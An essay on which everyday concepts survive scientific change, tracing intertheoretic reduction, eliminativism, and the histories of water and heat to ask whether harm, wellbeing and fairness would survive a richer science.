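# Which everyday concepts survive scientific revolutions, and what this suggests about harm, wellbeing and fairness

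## The question and the terms it needs

When scientists replace one picture of the world with another, some everyday concepts survive and others do not. The chemistry of the 1780s gives an example of each. Until then chemists, like the ancient Greek philosophers, took water to be an element. In that decade some of them first proposed that it was a compound, and general agreement on the formula H2O came only in the 1860s, according to the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2012) in *Water*. People went on speaking of water even after they gave up the false theory of it they had held for some two thousand years. Chemists had also supposed that burning bodies give off a fiery substance called phlogiston, but after the same upheaval they came to speak of it only as a past error.

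People learn the everyday concepts of harm, wellbeing and fairness in childhood and apply them with some confidence, though they argue about hard cases and mostly have no developed theory of what the words stand for. Suppose they gained a much richer account of the world, including, say, a finished science of the brain and a far deeper understanding of societies. They might learn surprising things about harm and go on talking about it. They might instead conclude that nothing had ever been harmful in the sense they had meant, and stop using the word. The result might also fall somewhere in between, and it might differ for each of the three concepts. We could look for evidence in the history of science, but how good that evidence is depends on what determined whether earlier concepts survived.

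### The terms

A *folk concept* is one that ordinary people use without scientific training, such as water, fish or harm. A *value concept* is one that people use to evaluate. Harm, wellbeing, fairness and good are both folk concepts and value concepts. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties that exist according to a theory, a person or a machine's model of the world. People who explained strange behaviour by possession had demons in their ontology, but a psychiatrist who explains the same behaviour by schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome does not.

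The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it correctly applies to. The extension of water includes rain but not a glass of gin, even if someone mistakes the gin for water.

*Reduction* means explaining an older theory's success by reconstructing its laws, at least approximately, within a newer theory. Physicists can derive something very close to Newton's law of gravitation from Einstein's general relativity when gravity is weak and things move slowly, and this explains why Newton's law worked as well as it did. *Elimination* means no longer claiming that anything falls under a concept, as happened with demons. *Reconstruction* means keeping a word but deliberately changing its meaning. For example, a philosopher might propose that "a person's good" should from now on mean that person's happiness.

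Ramsey (2024) compares demons with light in *Eliminative Materialism*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the view that beliefs and other familiar mental states may not exist. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and changed their conception of it dramatically, but they never said that light did not exist. Demons were too unlike anything in the later theories of mental disorder for anyone to identify them with something in those theories. Ramsey treats complete reduction and complete elimination as the ends of a continuum, because scientists have often revised the concepts of a flawed theory and dropped only some of them.

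A word, the beliefs people attach to it and its extension (the things it applies to) are easily confused, but they can change separately. Doctors have dropped the word "consumption", but its extension survives as the disease they now call tuberculosis. With water, the beliefs changed. Newton, Hume and Kant had no idea that water was H2O, but what they called water was still, near enough, what a chemist calls water. Moral terms can change in extension. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) cites a commonplace of anthropology that tribal peoples often have one word for both their own tribe and humanity, and do not regard outsiders as full people to whom the usual obligations apply. Over history, with many reversals, the extension of such moral categories has widened towards the whole species.

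Philosophers of mind fell into this confusion in the 1960s. Richard Rorty appeared to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are just brain processes. According to Ramsey, William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that these claims are incompatible. If sensations are brain processes, then sensations exist, and a scientist who prefers the vocabulary of neurology has changed only the words. W. V. O. Quine had suggested earlier that there was no interesting difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and denying that mental states exist. That attitude may be tolerable towards sensations in a laboratory, but it is harder to take towards harm, because "there is no such thing as harm" and "harm is the frustration of what people want" would lead to very different advice for somebody who is wondering whether to stop.

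It also matters whether scientists or ordinary speakers keep a concept. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which cuts across the natural kinds of plants and depends heavily on what people want in their gardens. Yet, as Ramsey points out, it would be wrong to say that there are no weeds, and the same goes for clothing and pets. If a finished neuroscience had no place for the word "harm", that alone would only put harm in the same class as weeds. To class it with demons, somebody would have to show that nothing fits the concept.

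### The historical argument

Paul Churchland, the best-known defender of eliminating belief and desire, used the history of folk theories in 1981 to support his case. He argued that ordinary people's physics, biology and epidemiology had all turned out to be radically mistaken, and that it would be remarkable if they had got the mind right, since it is far more complex. But a false theory can still be about something real. People were badly wrong about how plague spread, for example, but the disease existed. The high rate of failure among folk theories therefore leaves open which folk concepts will survive.

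A better argument has to name whatever made the difference. Call it F. The historical argument then runs:

1. People kept those past concepts that had feature F, and dropped those that lacked it.
2. Harm, wellbeing and fairness have F. (On the pessimistic version, they lack it.)
3. A richer ontology would act on these concepts in the way that past scientific revolutions acted on earlier ones.
4. So people will keep harm, wellbeing and fairness. (On the pessimistic version, they will drop them.)

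The conclusion is a prediction about what people will do with their concepts. We would need a further step to establish what they ought to do with them. Premise 2 also allows a mixed answer, since harm might have F while fairness lacks it.

The literature on conceptual change offers at least five candidates for F:

- **Smooth reduction.** The newer theory can reproduce, closely enough, the laws in which the old concept figured.
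- **Secure reference.** The word attaches to something real in a way that does not depend on its users having true beliefs about that thing. Philosophers disagree about how words do this, and some hold that a word refers only to what fits the description its users associate with it.
- **No false non-negotiable commitment.** A non-negotiable commitment is a belief so central to a concept that people who rejected it would not count as having the concept. A concept has this feature if the new ontology contradicts no such belief.
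- **A lasting human purpose.** People go on needing the concept for something, such as cooking, farming or settling disputes, whatever the scientists decide.
- **Unity.** The concept turns out to cover one thing. The opposite discovery, that it covers several different things, is *splitting*.

A concept can have several of these features at once, which makes premise 1 harder to test. There are perhaps a dozen famous cases, and with so few it is easy to find, after the fact, some feature that all the surviving concepts share. A fairer test would be to choose a feature first and then check it against cases that were not used to choose it.

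To say that scientists rightly eliminated a concept is to say that the old word referred to nothing. The philosopher Stephen Stich, who once supported eliminating the concept of belief, came to doubt that any principled criterion settles how badly a theory must misdescribe the world before its words fail to refer. If he is right, whether a concept counts as "kept" or "dropped" depends partly on how people chose to talk. Ramsey replies that hardly anyone would say that "demon" or "black bile" refers to something real, and that people can recognise such failures without an agreed theory of them. This reply works for the clear cases, and an argument from history can start there. It helps less with concepts in the middle of Ramsey's continuum, where some value concepts may end up.

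### Whether value concepts belong with the historical cases

Premise 3 is doubtful from the start, because people use value concepts to guide action as well as to describe. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, begins with the descriptive use. Statements about what is good for a person obey the rules of logic, and people believe them, assert them and defend them with evidence. People also use them to explain things, as when they say that a man has fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment now that he has a clearer idea of what is good for him. In these respects they resemble statements about water. But telling someone that a job would be bad for her is normally also a way of advising her against taking it, whereas telling her that water is H2O doesn't advise her to do anything.

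The guiding role makes it hard to say how far a value concept can be revised before it becomes a different concept. Railton considers a hedonist who identifies a person's good with happiness and gives up the idea that it gives rise to "rational commands", demands of reason that bind an agent whatever he wants. A critic may say that such commands were always part of what people meant by "good", and that the hedonist has revised so much that he has changed the subject. The hedonist can answer that philosophers added the idea of rational commands and that ordinary speakers never relied on it. When chemists gave up the belief that water is an element, they were still talking about water. But there is a real dispute about whether the hedonist is still talking about a person's good, and more knowledge of brains or societies might not settle it.

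The guiding role of value concepts does not put them out of reach of the historical argument. One could object that nobody introduced fairness as a hypothesis to explain an observation, so no better explanation can replace it. Critics of Churchland defended belief and desire in the same way, saying that everyday talk about the mind was never a theory. Ramsey replies that cherubs presumably never belonged to any quasi-scientific theory either, and this is no reason to think they might exist. On his account, elimination requires only that a concept sets requirements which a thing must meet to fall under it, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Value concepts do seem to set requirements, since an arrangement cannot be unfair just because somebody calls it so. But because these concepts guide action, some of their requirements may concern reasons for action, and no past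 revolution in chemistry or physics had to deal with requirements of that kind.

Some evidence on the other side suggests that value concepts do explanatory work much as scientific ones do. In *Moral Realism*, Railton imagines a society that all its members believe to be just, although its arrangements discount the interests of one group. Alienation, loss of morale and a decline in the effectiveness of authority may set in well before anybody's belief about justice changes, so a change in belief cannot explain them. Railton argues that these troubles arise because the society departs from "social rationality", roughly what would be rational from a point of view that takes in everyone's interests. He considers this a plausible standard of moral rightness, but claims to offer only the skeleton of a theory. A sceptic can accept the whole story and still say that the discounted interests explain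 the troubles, and that the observer adds the word "unjust" only as a comment. If Railton is right that discounting the group's interests and injustice are the same thing, premise 3 becomes much more plausible for justice and fairness.

In his own history, though, moral categories widened largely through conflict. His examples of excluded groups pressing their interests include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for suffrage, civil rights and collective bargaining. Nobody had to discover a new kind of thing for the categories to widen. If value concepts change mainly under pressures like these, a new ontology may affect them less than it affected the concept of phlogiston.

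The other reason for doubt is the choice of cases. Chang (2011), in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, names some well-known concepts that science has abandoned: the ether that physicists thought carried light, the heat fluid caloric, phlogiston, the four humours of ancient medicine, and entelechy, an inner principle that some biologists thought directed living things. All of these are *explanatory posits*, things people assumed to exist in order to explain something familiar. The humours did guide what doctors prescribed, but nobody used any of the five to judge whether a person had been wronged. Witchcraft comes closer, because calling a woman a witch condemned her as well as explaining a misfortune. But it is only one case, and drawing conclusions about fairness from the history of theories of heat is a large extrapolation.

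Writers also tend to choose examples that suit their view, citing demons and crystal spheres if they expect everyday concepts to be eliminated, or light and water if they expect them to survive. Concepts that survived without dispute, like river or bread, are rarely discussed because historians had no quarrel to record. The examples discussed therefore probably overstate how often revolutions threaten everyday concepts.

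Phlogiston, the standard example of a dropped concept, is a less settled case than its use in these arguments suggests. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that chemists gave it up more slowly and less unanimously than is usually claimed, and that the evidence of the time did not compel them to. He reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher disagrees and holds that the accumulated evidence did decide the matter. Kusch, in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, also criticises Chang's account. If Chang is right, the different treatment of phlogiston and water in the 1780s may have had as much to do with the chemists as with the concepts.

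## Smooth and bumpy reduction of one theory to another

If concepts survive through smooth reduction, we need a way to tell smooth reductions from bumpy ones. Philosophers of science have given three main accounts of reduction since the 1960s, each meant to fix problems with the one before. Nearly all of them use the same example, explaining a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules.

### Nagel's derivation and the gas law

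Ernest Nagel gave the classical account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). To reduce an old theory, on his view, is to deduce its laws from those of a new one. This runs into an obstacle at once. The old gas law mentions temperature, and Newton's mechanics has no such term, so nobody can deduce a sentence about temperature from mechanics alone. Nagel therefore added *bridge laws*, which connect terms of the old theory with terms of the new one. A full derivation, as the philosopher Robert McCauley, in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, sets it out, needs four kinds of premise:

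1. at least one law of the new theory;
2. a statement that the conditions this law requires are met;
3. the bridge laws;
4. a statement that the bridge laws' own conditions are met, since a bridge law may hold for gases and fail elsewhere.

Take N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed v bounces off, crosses the box and comes back after a time 2L/v. Each bounce reverses its momentum and so delivers 2mv to the wall, which makes the average force mv²/L. To get the pressure p, add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall. Only a third of the molecules' motion, on average, is in the direction of any one wall. With V for the volume of the box, the result is

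pV = (2/3) N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule).

Experimenters had already found, without any assumption about molecules, that

pV = NkT,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. N cancels, and

mean kinetic energy = (3/2) kT.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at about 517 metres per second. A helium atom at the same temperature has the same energy but is much lighter, so it travels at nearly 1,400 metres per second.

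The last equation is the bridge law. Paul and Patricia Churchland, the philosophers who did most to apply this subject to the mind, set out the same two gas laws in their paper *Intertheoretic Reduction*. In their account, physicists found that the average energy of the molecules had the same causes and effects they had attributed to temperature, and concluded that the two were one thing.

### How far the identity reaches

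"Temperature is mean kinetic energy" is true only in some cases. Even for nitrogen, only the energy of the molecules' travel counts, not the energy of their tumbling. In a piece of copper at 300 K, the electrons that carry current have a mean kinetic energy roughly a hundred times that of gas molecules at the same temperature, and they would keep almost all of it if the copper cooled to near absolute zero. The radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, although it contains no molecules.

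Physicists cover all these cases with a more abstract definition. Entropy, S, measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe of a system. Temperature measures how much the entropy grows when the system gains a little energy E, with its volume and number of particles fixed:

1/T = dS/dE.

A cold body gains more entropy from a given amount of energy than a hot body loses by giving it up. Total entropy therefore rises when energy passes from hot to cold, which is why heat flows that way. For a monatomic ideal gas, the part of the entropy S that depends on the energy E is (3/2)Nk ln E. Differentiating gives 1/T = 3Nk/(2E), so the energy per atom, E/N, is (3/2)kT. The bridge law is therefore a special case of the definition 1/T = dS/dE.

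Even this reduction is not entirely smooth. Patricia Churchland (1982), in *Mind-brain reduction*, points out that the entropy of classical thermodynamics has no single counterpart in the statistical theory. Ludwig Boltzmann defined one candidate and J. Willard Gibbs two more, and she holds that classical entropy is not identical to any of them. She still places the case near the smooth end of the range, but warns against taking it as typical of reduction in the sciences.

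### When the old theory is false

Whatever follows from true premises is true, which is a problem for Nagel because some of the laws to be deduced are slightly false. Real gases depart slightly from pV = NkT, and planets pull one another off their elliptical orbits. Galileo took the acceleration of a falling body to be constant, but on Newton's theory it grows by about 0.003 per cent over a drop of a hundred metres. If a false law follows from the new theory and some further premises, one of those premises must be false.

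Ronald Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, defends Nagel on this point. The false premise can be a simplifying assumption, such as that molecules have no size, rather than part of the new theory. In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner had instead proposed deducing a corrected version of the old theory and requiring a strong analogy between it and the original. In Galileo's case, the corrected law includes the tiny increase. The two laws are close enough to explain why his measurements seemed to support the original.

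Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and later John Bickle built the third account, which its supporters call the "new wave". They added the condition that the corrected version must use only the new theory's vocabulary. Churchland called this version an *image* of the old theory. For gases the image is pV = (2/3)N × (mean kinetic energy), which has no term for temperature. Temperature comes in only afterwards, when we pair it with 2/(3k) × (mean kinetic energy) to show which substitution gives back the familiar law.

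How closely the image matches the old theory then determines how much of the old ontology people may keep. If the simplifying assumptions are not wildly false and most of the old principles have close counterparts, the reduction is smooth, and people may identify the things the old theory described with things in the new one. If few of the principles have counterparts, people have to give up the old ontology. Churchland insisted that the identity claim results from a smooth reduction and is not a premise in the deduction. This makes smoothness an attractive criterion of survival, because it seems enough to compare two theories to find out whether temperature exists.

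### The Churchlands' scale

Churchland and Churchland place reductions from the history of physics and chemistry on a scale from smooth to bumpy. They put Kepler's laws of planetary motion near the smooth end, because Newton could deduce them from his mechanics by assuming that a planet's mass is negligible beside the sun's. This is slightly false. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, is off by about that fraction. Newton's theory kept planets and orbits, though the heavens lost their supernatural character.

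Newton's own mechanics reduces less smoothly to special relativity. If all bodies move much more slowly than light, special relativity entails laws that give almost the same predictions as Newton's. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, the relativistic correction to a length is about five parts in a billion. But the Churchlands argue that the two sets of laws describe different worlds, because Newton treated length and mass as properties a body has by itself, whereas in relativity a body has them only relative to a frame of reference. This is true of length but less clearly true of mass, because most physicists today use "mass" for a quantity that is the same in every frame.

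At the far end is phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no resources for building even a rough image of it, and chemists eliminated it.

A theory can survive a failed attempt to reduce it to another. For forty years physicists expected to reduce Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism to the mechanics of an ether that filled space. Special relativity ruled out such an ether, and Maxwell's theory survived as a fundamental theory. A failed reduction can therefore count against the theory that was supposed to do the reducing. So even if nobody has managed to reduce harm to something else, it doesn't follow that harm is unreal.

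### The case against beliefs and desires

The Churchlands developed the scale largely to apply it to the mind. *Eliminative materialism* is the thesis that commonsense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, is a seriously defective theory that a mature neuroscience will replace. *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction* (Wright, 2000) quotes a later definition by Patricia Churchland that also covers substantial revision, so the word "eliminative" slightly overstates the thesis.

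We might say that a bus driver stopped because he heard the bell, believed that a passenger wanted to get off and wished to let her off. Patricia Churchland argues that explanations like this rely on unspoken generalisations about beliefs, desires and actions, and that a body of such generalisations is a theory even if nobody ever invented it. She argues that this theory cannot explain sleep, learning, memory or mental illness, and that it has seen virtually no significant improvement since Plato. It also identifies beliefs by sentences ("he believes *that the bus is late*"), which makes it hard to extend to infants and animals. She concludes that a theory with these faults is unlikely to have a close counterpart in neuroscience.

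Introspection seems to rule out this conclusion, since people apparently just notice that they have desires. She answers with an example from astronomy. Ancient observers believed that the stars were fixed to a vast sphere around the earth, and they thought they saw it turn every night, but there was no sphere. The same reply applies to anyone who says he can simply see that a beaten child has been harmed. He may well be right, but feeling that he observes the harm directly does not prove it.

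None of this shows that the replacement will happen. Churchland and Churchland say only that "perhaps" beliefs and the will are candidates for elimination, and they find the evidence conflicting. Bickle expected commonsense psychology to fall near the middle of the scale. Wright thinks Bickle's premises place it closer to elimination, because on Bickle's account nothing in the brain has the sentence-like structure that beliefs are supposed to have.

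### Levels and successive theories

Suppose the match between psychology and neuroscience does turn out to be poor. McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, denies that elimination would follow. The standard eliminations, he argues, happened when one theory succeeded another at the same level of analysis. Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists offered rival accounts of burning, and chemistry could not keep both for long. Psychology and neuroscience are at different levels and exist side by side. His distinction yields four situations:

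| | Close match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive theories at one level** | The new theory corrects the old one, which people still use for easy calculations (Newton after Einstein) | Scientists drop the old theory and its ontology (phlogiston) |
| **Theories at different levels** | Each limits what the other can claim, and both remain in use (thermodynamics and statistical mechanics) | Both remain in use and explain different aspects of the same events (psychology and neuroscience) |

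McCauley found no precedent for elimination in the bottom row. Even after the reduction of thermodynamics, he notes, no one suggested denying that gases, pressures or temperatures are real. He also borrows an argument from William Wimsatt that reverses the Churchlands' inference. If nobody can translate a higher-level theory into the lower-level one, the higher-level theory becomes harder to replace, because it is the only practical way of handling the regularities it describes.

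The vital spirit that biologists once credited to living things is a possible counterexample. It is on the Churchlands' own list of eliminated entities, and the explanations that made it unnecessary came largely from chemistry, a lower level. In his later paper, McCauley allows that levels are hard to tell apart early in a science's history. He restricts his claim to large-scale eliminations after the higher-level science has acquired its own journals, university departments and funding. He argues that a mature science is largely defined by its theories, so scientists who eliminated those theories would risk eliminating the science. The restriction is reasonable, but it means his claim doesn't cover folk concepts, which have no university departments to defend them.

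He did not expect commonsense psychology to last either. He thought that experimental cognitive psychology, which works at the same level, might eventually replace it. By the same reasoning, neuroscience is less of a threat to the concept of harm than another account of what is good and bad for people would be, if that account served the same everyday purposes better. Wright objects that a concept can also fail without a rival. His example is seeing a ghost, which would require a non-physical thing to reflect light. If that is right, the distinction between levels does not protect a concept with incoherent requirements.

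McCauley also points out that smooth reductions don't guarantee a concept's survival, because small corrections add up. Aristotle's followers thought that bodies had natural motions, such as falling towards the centre of the world. Galileo kept some of this idea, Kepler and Descartes each removed part of it, and by the time Newton had finished, nothing was left. A concept might therefore survive each step largely intact and still be gone at the end. A "much richer account of the world" would presumably arrive in many steps.

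### Who decides how close is close enough

The scale depends on how similar the old and new theories are, but its inventors never say how to measure similarity. Endicott mainly objects that the new-wave account collapses into Schaffner's and, at the smooth end, into Nagel's. But he also reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that a good deal depends on the unstated constraints on the mapping between old and new terms, and he asks how anyone could pair up radically mismatched terms. Wright finds the model "silent on how particular cases fall".

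Endicott's chief objection is that reduction and elimination differ in kind. Reduction refines an account of something that exists, while elimination denies that the thing exists, and refining an account never amounts to that denial, however far it goes. He compares calling an outright replacement a "bumpy reduction" to calling a divorce a bumpy marriage. A defender could answer that many yes-or-no matters depend on differences of degree, as being bald depends on the number of hairs. She would then need to say roughly where the line falls, which brings back the problem of similarity.

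Patricia Churchland conceded in 1982 that no useful formal criteria exist for deciding when an old term and a new one are close enough to be identified with each other. She wrote that the decision depends partly on the whims of leading investigators, the wish to break with old habits of thought, and even the chance of winning grants. She did not think this mattered much, because what counts is whether the new theory is better. That is a fair answer for a scientist choosing between theories, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use smoothness to predict which concepts people will keep, because the decision to keep a concept helps determine whether the reduction counts as smooth.

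The standard cases are hard to classify, even for writers who agree about the physics. In their joint paper, the Churchlands put the identity of heat with molecular motion at the smooth end. According to Wright, new-wave reductionists put temperature towards the middle, because no actual gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. Patricia Churchland holds that if relativity is right, Newtonian mass does not exist, while McCauley treats the same transition as a correction that leaves much of the old ontology in place.

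Even when everyone agrees that a reduction is smooth, its smoothness can also mislead about which concepts survive. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through, while thinking of light as vibrations in an ether. Maxwell's theory yields the same equations, but physicists dropped the ether anyway. The criterion does separate extreme cases like light and phlogiston well, but few people needed a criterion for those.

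### What theory "harm" belongs to

Reduction is a relation between theories, so a reduction of harm needs a theory of harm to start from. There may be one by Patricia Churchland's test, because people explain and predict behaviour with generalisations about harm. For example, people avoid what they expect to harm them, and they resent those who harm them on purpose. These generalisations are mostly part of commonsense psychology. If a later theory rejected beliefs and desires, it would undermine them, along with any definition of harm as the frustration of desire. A definition in terms of pain or injury would be less affected.

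Other claims about harm belong to medicine. Lead harms children, for example, and toxicologists can explain in some detail how it disturbs the growth of the brain and lowers intelligence. They explain the lowered intelligence but take it for granted, as everyone does, that this is a harm, so their explanation only looks like a smooth reduction.

A reduction of harm in general would also have to cover very different cases. A broken leg harms a person, and many people think she is also harmed by a slander that she never hears about and that leaves no trace in her brain. Hilary Putnam and Fodor used this kind of variety to argue that no bridge laws connect psychology to neuroscience. Endicott accepts their argument and concludes that the new-wave account must therefore place psychology at the replacement end of the scale. The example of temperature suggests that this conclusion is too quick.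 Gases, metals and radiation have temperatures for different microscopic reasons, and physicists responded with a more abstract definition that covered them all. Philosophers have also proposed abstract definitions of harm, for instance that an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But "worse off" is itself evaluative, whereas physicists can count arrangements and measure energy without already knowing what temperature is.

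The remaining principles use harm to guide action, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people for fun. Reducing a theory means explaining its success, and it is not obvious what would count as success for a principle that predicts nothing. Physicists had reason to identify temperature with molecular energy because two independently supported gas laws agreed in everything except one term on each side, but nobody has a comparable pair of laws for harm.

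## Concepts that survived: water, heat and life

Water, heat and life are the usual examples of everyday concepts that outlived people's theories about them. Chemists argued for some eighty years before agreeing on water's formula. Physicists gave "heat" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech, and biologists still don't agree on what life is. None of these concepts survived quite as temperature did, when two independently supported equations turned out to match.

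### Water from element to compound

Many people who thought water was an element also thought it could turn into earth, because even distilled water left a solid residue when they boiled it away in a glass vessel. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist, tested this around 1769 by heating water in a sealed glass vessel for 101 days. The residue weighed about as much as the glass had lost, so it had come from the glass. This refuted the belief that water could turn into earth, but it gave no reason to doubt that water was an element.

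Henry Cavendish produced evidence that water is a compound in 1781, though he didn't draw that conclusion. He exploded hydrogen with oxygen and collected nearly pure water, which weighed about as much as the gases that had disappeared. He thought both gases already contained water, one combined with too much phlogiston and the other with too little, and that the explosion released it. Lavoisier repeated the experiment in 1783 and argued that water was a compound of the two gases. He also took water apart by passing steam through a red-hot iron gun barrel. The iron took up the oxygen, and hydrogen came out.

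There was still room to doubt that water was a compound. In 1800, experimenters first split water with an electric current, and the two gases appeared at wires some distance apart. This was odd if each particle of water was breaking in two. The German physicist Johann Ritter proposed that water was an element after all, which became oxygen when combined with positive electricity and hydrogen when combined with negative electricity.

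Chemists who accepted that water was a compound still had to find its formula. One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to form water. If the formula is HO, an oxygen atom must weigh eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if the formula is H2O, sixteen times as much. Nobody could weigh an atom, so chemists could not find either the formula or the atomic weights without already knowing the other. John Dalton chose HO because it was the simplest formula.

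Amedeo Avogadro argued for H2O in 1811. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, and he assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. But the product is two volumes of steam, so each particle of oxygen would have to split in half. It would therefore have to contain at least two atoms, and most chemists saw no reason why identical atoms should stick together. Better evidence came from reactions that replace the hydrogen in water. Potassium drives out half of it, and chemists could replace the other half separately. An atom cannot be halved, so a particle of water must contain at least two atoms of hydrogen. Hasok Chang, who follows the dispute in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), defends the chemists who wrote HO on the grounds that their evidence was compatible with several systems of atomic weights.

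Throughout that time, chemists agreed about which bottles contained water. Cavendish and Lavoisier could dispute what had formed in the apparatus only because they both recognised it as water by its taste, weight and behaviour. Chemists gave up the beliefs that water was an element and that it could turn into earth, but they kept nearly everything a cook or a sailor knew about it.

### How exact the formula is

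Even "water is H2O" needs some qualification. In pure water at room temperature, about one molecule in 550 million is split into ions at any moment, and without those ions pure water would hardly conduct electricity. Weak bonds link the other molecules, breaking and re-forming within a few trillionths of a second. Water's high boiling point depends on these bonds, and a single molecule of H2O has no boiling point. A chemist who says that water is H2O therefore means something like "what you get when a great many H2O molecules are together and free to interact".

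Isotopes raise a harder problem. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, which has an extra neutron and weighs twice as much. Scott Soames, in *Is H2O a Liquid*, points out that ordinary "pure" water often contains small amounts of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier isotope, and that people often count deuterium oxide, or heavy water, as a kind of water. But heavy water freezes at 3.8 °C, and tobacco seeds do not germinate in it. A gardener would have some reason to reject it as water, though a chemist who counted only protons and electrons would not. The discovery that water is H2O doesn't settle the disagreement, because it leaves open whether "H" includes deuterium.

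Philosophers who use water as an example often assume that the everyday kind matches a chemical kind whose members are all the molecules with the formula H2O. According to Michael Weisberg's *Water is not H2O*, this assumption is supposed to let scientists discover what ordinary words apply to. The concept of water also survived without a complete reduction to H2O. Thomas Polger's *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* describes a dispute about whether an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts, and had the concept of water, could work out from these alone that water is H2O. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson think so, while Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker do not, but both sides accept that nobody has ever given a complete reduction. If smooth reduction explains why people kept the concept, the prospect of one must have been enough.

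### What people call water

The psychologist Barbara Malt (1994) tested whether people go by chemistry when they decide what to call water. *Water Is Not H2O* reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Participants estimated how much H2O was in liquids that people call water and in liquids that they don't. If people judge whether a liquid is water by its H2O content, the liquids called water should have had the higher estimates.

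The estimates of H2O content did not separate water from other liquids. David Rose and Shaun Nichols report in *Teleological Essentialism* that participants, on average, thought tea was 91 per cent H2O and swimming-pool water 81.6 per cent, yet counted only the pool water as water. Malt found that a liquid's use, location and source may also influence what people call it.

The figures are the participants' beliefs, and some are far too low. Sea water is about 96.5 per cent H2O, and a clean swimming pool contains more than that. But brewed tea is over 99 per cent H2O, still more than sea water, so the puzzle would remain even if the participants had the chemistry right.

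The linguist Barbara Abbott defended the chemical view. According to Bryan Miller's *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data* (2007), she argued that people sort liquids by loose standards and would agree, if pressed for precision, that a soft drink such as Sprite is water. Critics answered that she was assuming what she needed to show. Miller adds that if she appeals to the vagueness of the word "water", she gives up the claim that chemical composition determines what it applies to. Her first point still has some merit, because a waiter who says "tea" tells the customer more than one who says "water", so people may avoid the less informative word without thinking it false.

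*Water is and is not H2O*, by Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe, reports an experiment that separates chemistry from appearance. It draws on the philosophers' story of Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical structure. Philosophers had mostly assumed that everyone would say this liquid is not water. In the experiment, 600 people recruited online each read a story about a strange sample of water, gold or tigers, which looked just like the familiar kind in only half of the stories. Participants then chose between three statements: that the sample belonged to the kind, that it did not, or that it did in one sense but in another sense was not truly a member at all. The results for the 391 people who passed both comprehension checks were as follows.

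| Sample | Both, in different senses | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read the standard story about water gave the standard philosophical answer. The long third option may have attracted people who were simply unsure, so in a second experiment 182 people rated the two halves of that statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the sample looked familiar, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't". Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues allow that some participants may have seen the sample as a borderline case, like a man of five foot eleven who is neither clearly tall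 nor clearly not tall.

The same team then varied the setting with another 456 participants. Some read that a university had to provide its students with water for a practical test, and others read that a town required approval before residents filled a home pool with water. Participants were more willing to call the strange liquid water under the town's rule than under the university's, which makes sense because a child can drown in the liquid whatever it is made of. They showed the same tendency with gold and tigers. The setting had a small effect, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

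Twin Earth is far-fetched, and people's answers to it may not show how they sort ordinary things. So Tobia and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, a laboratory fish identical to salmon except for genes that make it grow all year. They found the same effect of setting among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. But this case is only half realistic, because they also wrote that the fish "does not contain the genes of salmon". A real salmon with one altered growth gene would still have nearly all of them.

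These experiments make it seem less likely that "water" survived because ordinary speakers adopted the chemical definition. They accepted what chemists discovered about water's composition but went on sorting liquids partly by what they are for. The two standards rarely conflict, because almost everything that looks, tastes and behaves like water is mostly H2O.

### Heat

Joseph Black, who taught chemistry in Glasgow and later in Edinburgh, showed that thermometers do not measure how much heat a body contains, as most people who used them in the early eighteenth century had believed. One of his arguments concerned mixing water at 100 °F with an equal volume of mercury at 150 °F. If a degree always stood for the same amount of heat, the mixture should settle at 125 °F. Black gave the actual result as 120 °F (by modern values it is nearer 116). The mercury had cooled by 30 degrees and warmed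 the water by only 20, so the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of water.

Black's other argument came from melting ice. He hung two similar flasks in a large room at 47 °F, one holding ice at its melting point, 32 °F, and the other an equal weight of water at 33 °F. The water warmed by 7 degrees in half an hour, but the ice took ten and a half hours to melt and reach 40 °F. If heat entered both flasks at the same steady rate, the ice took in enough heat over those 21 half-hours to warm that weight of water by 21 × 7 = 147 degrees. Its temperature rose by only 8 degrees, so the other 139 degrees' worth of heat must have melted the ice without warming it. He called this heat *latent*, and the modern figure is 144 degrees.

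Physicists now write his two results as

Q = mcΔT and Q = mL.

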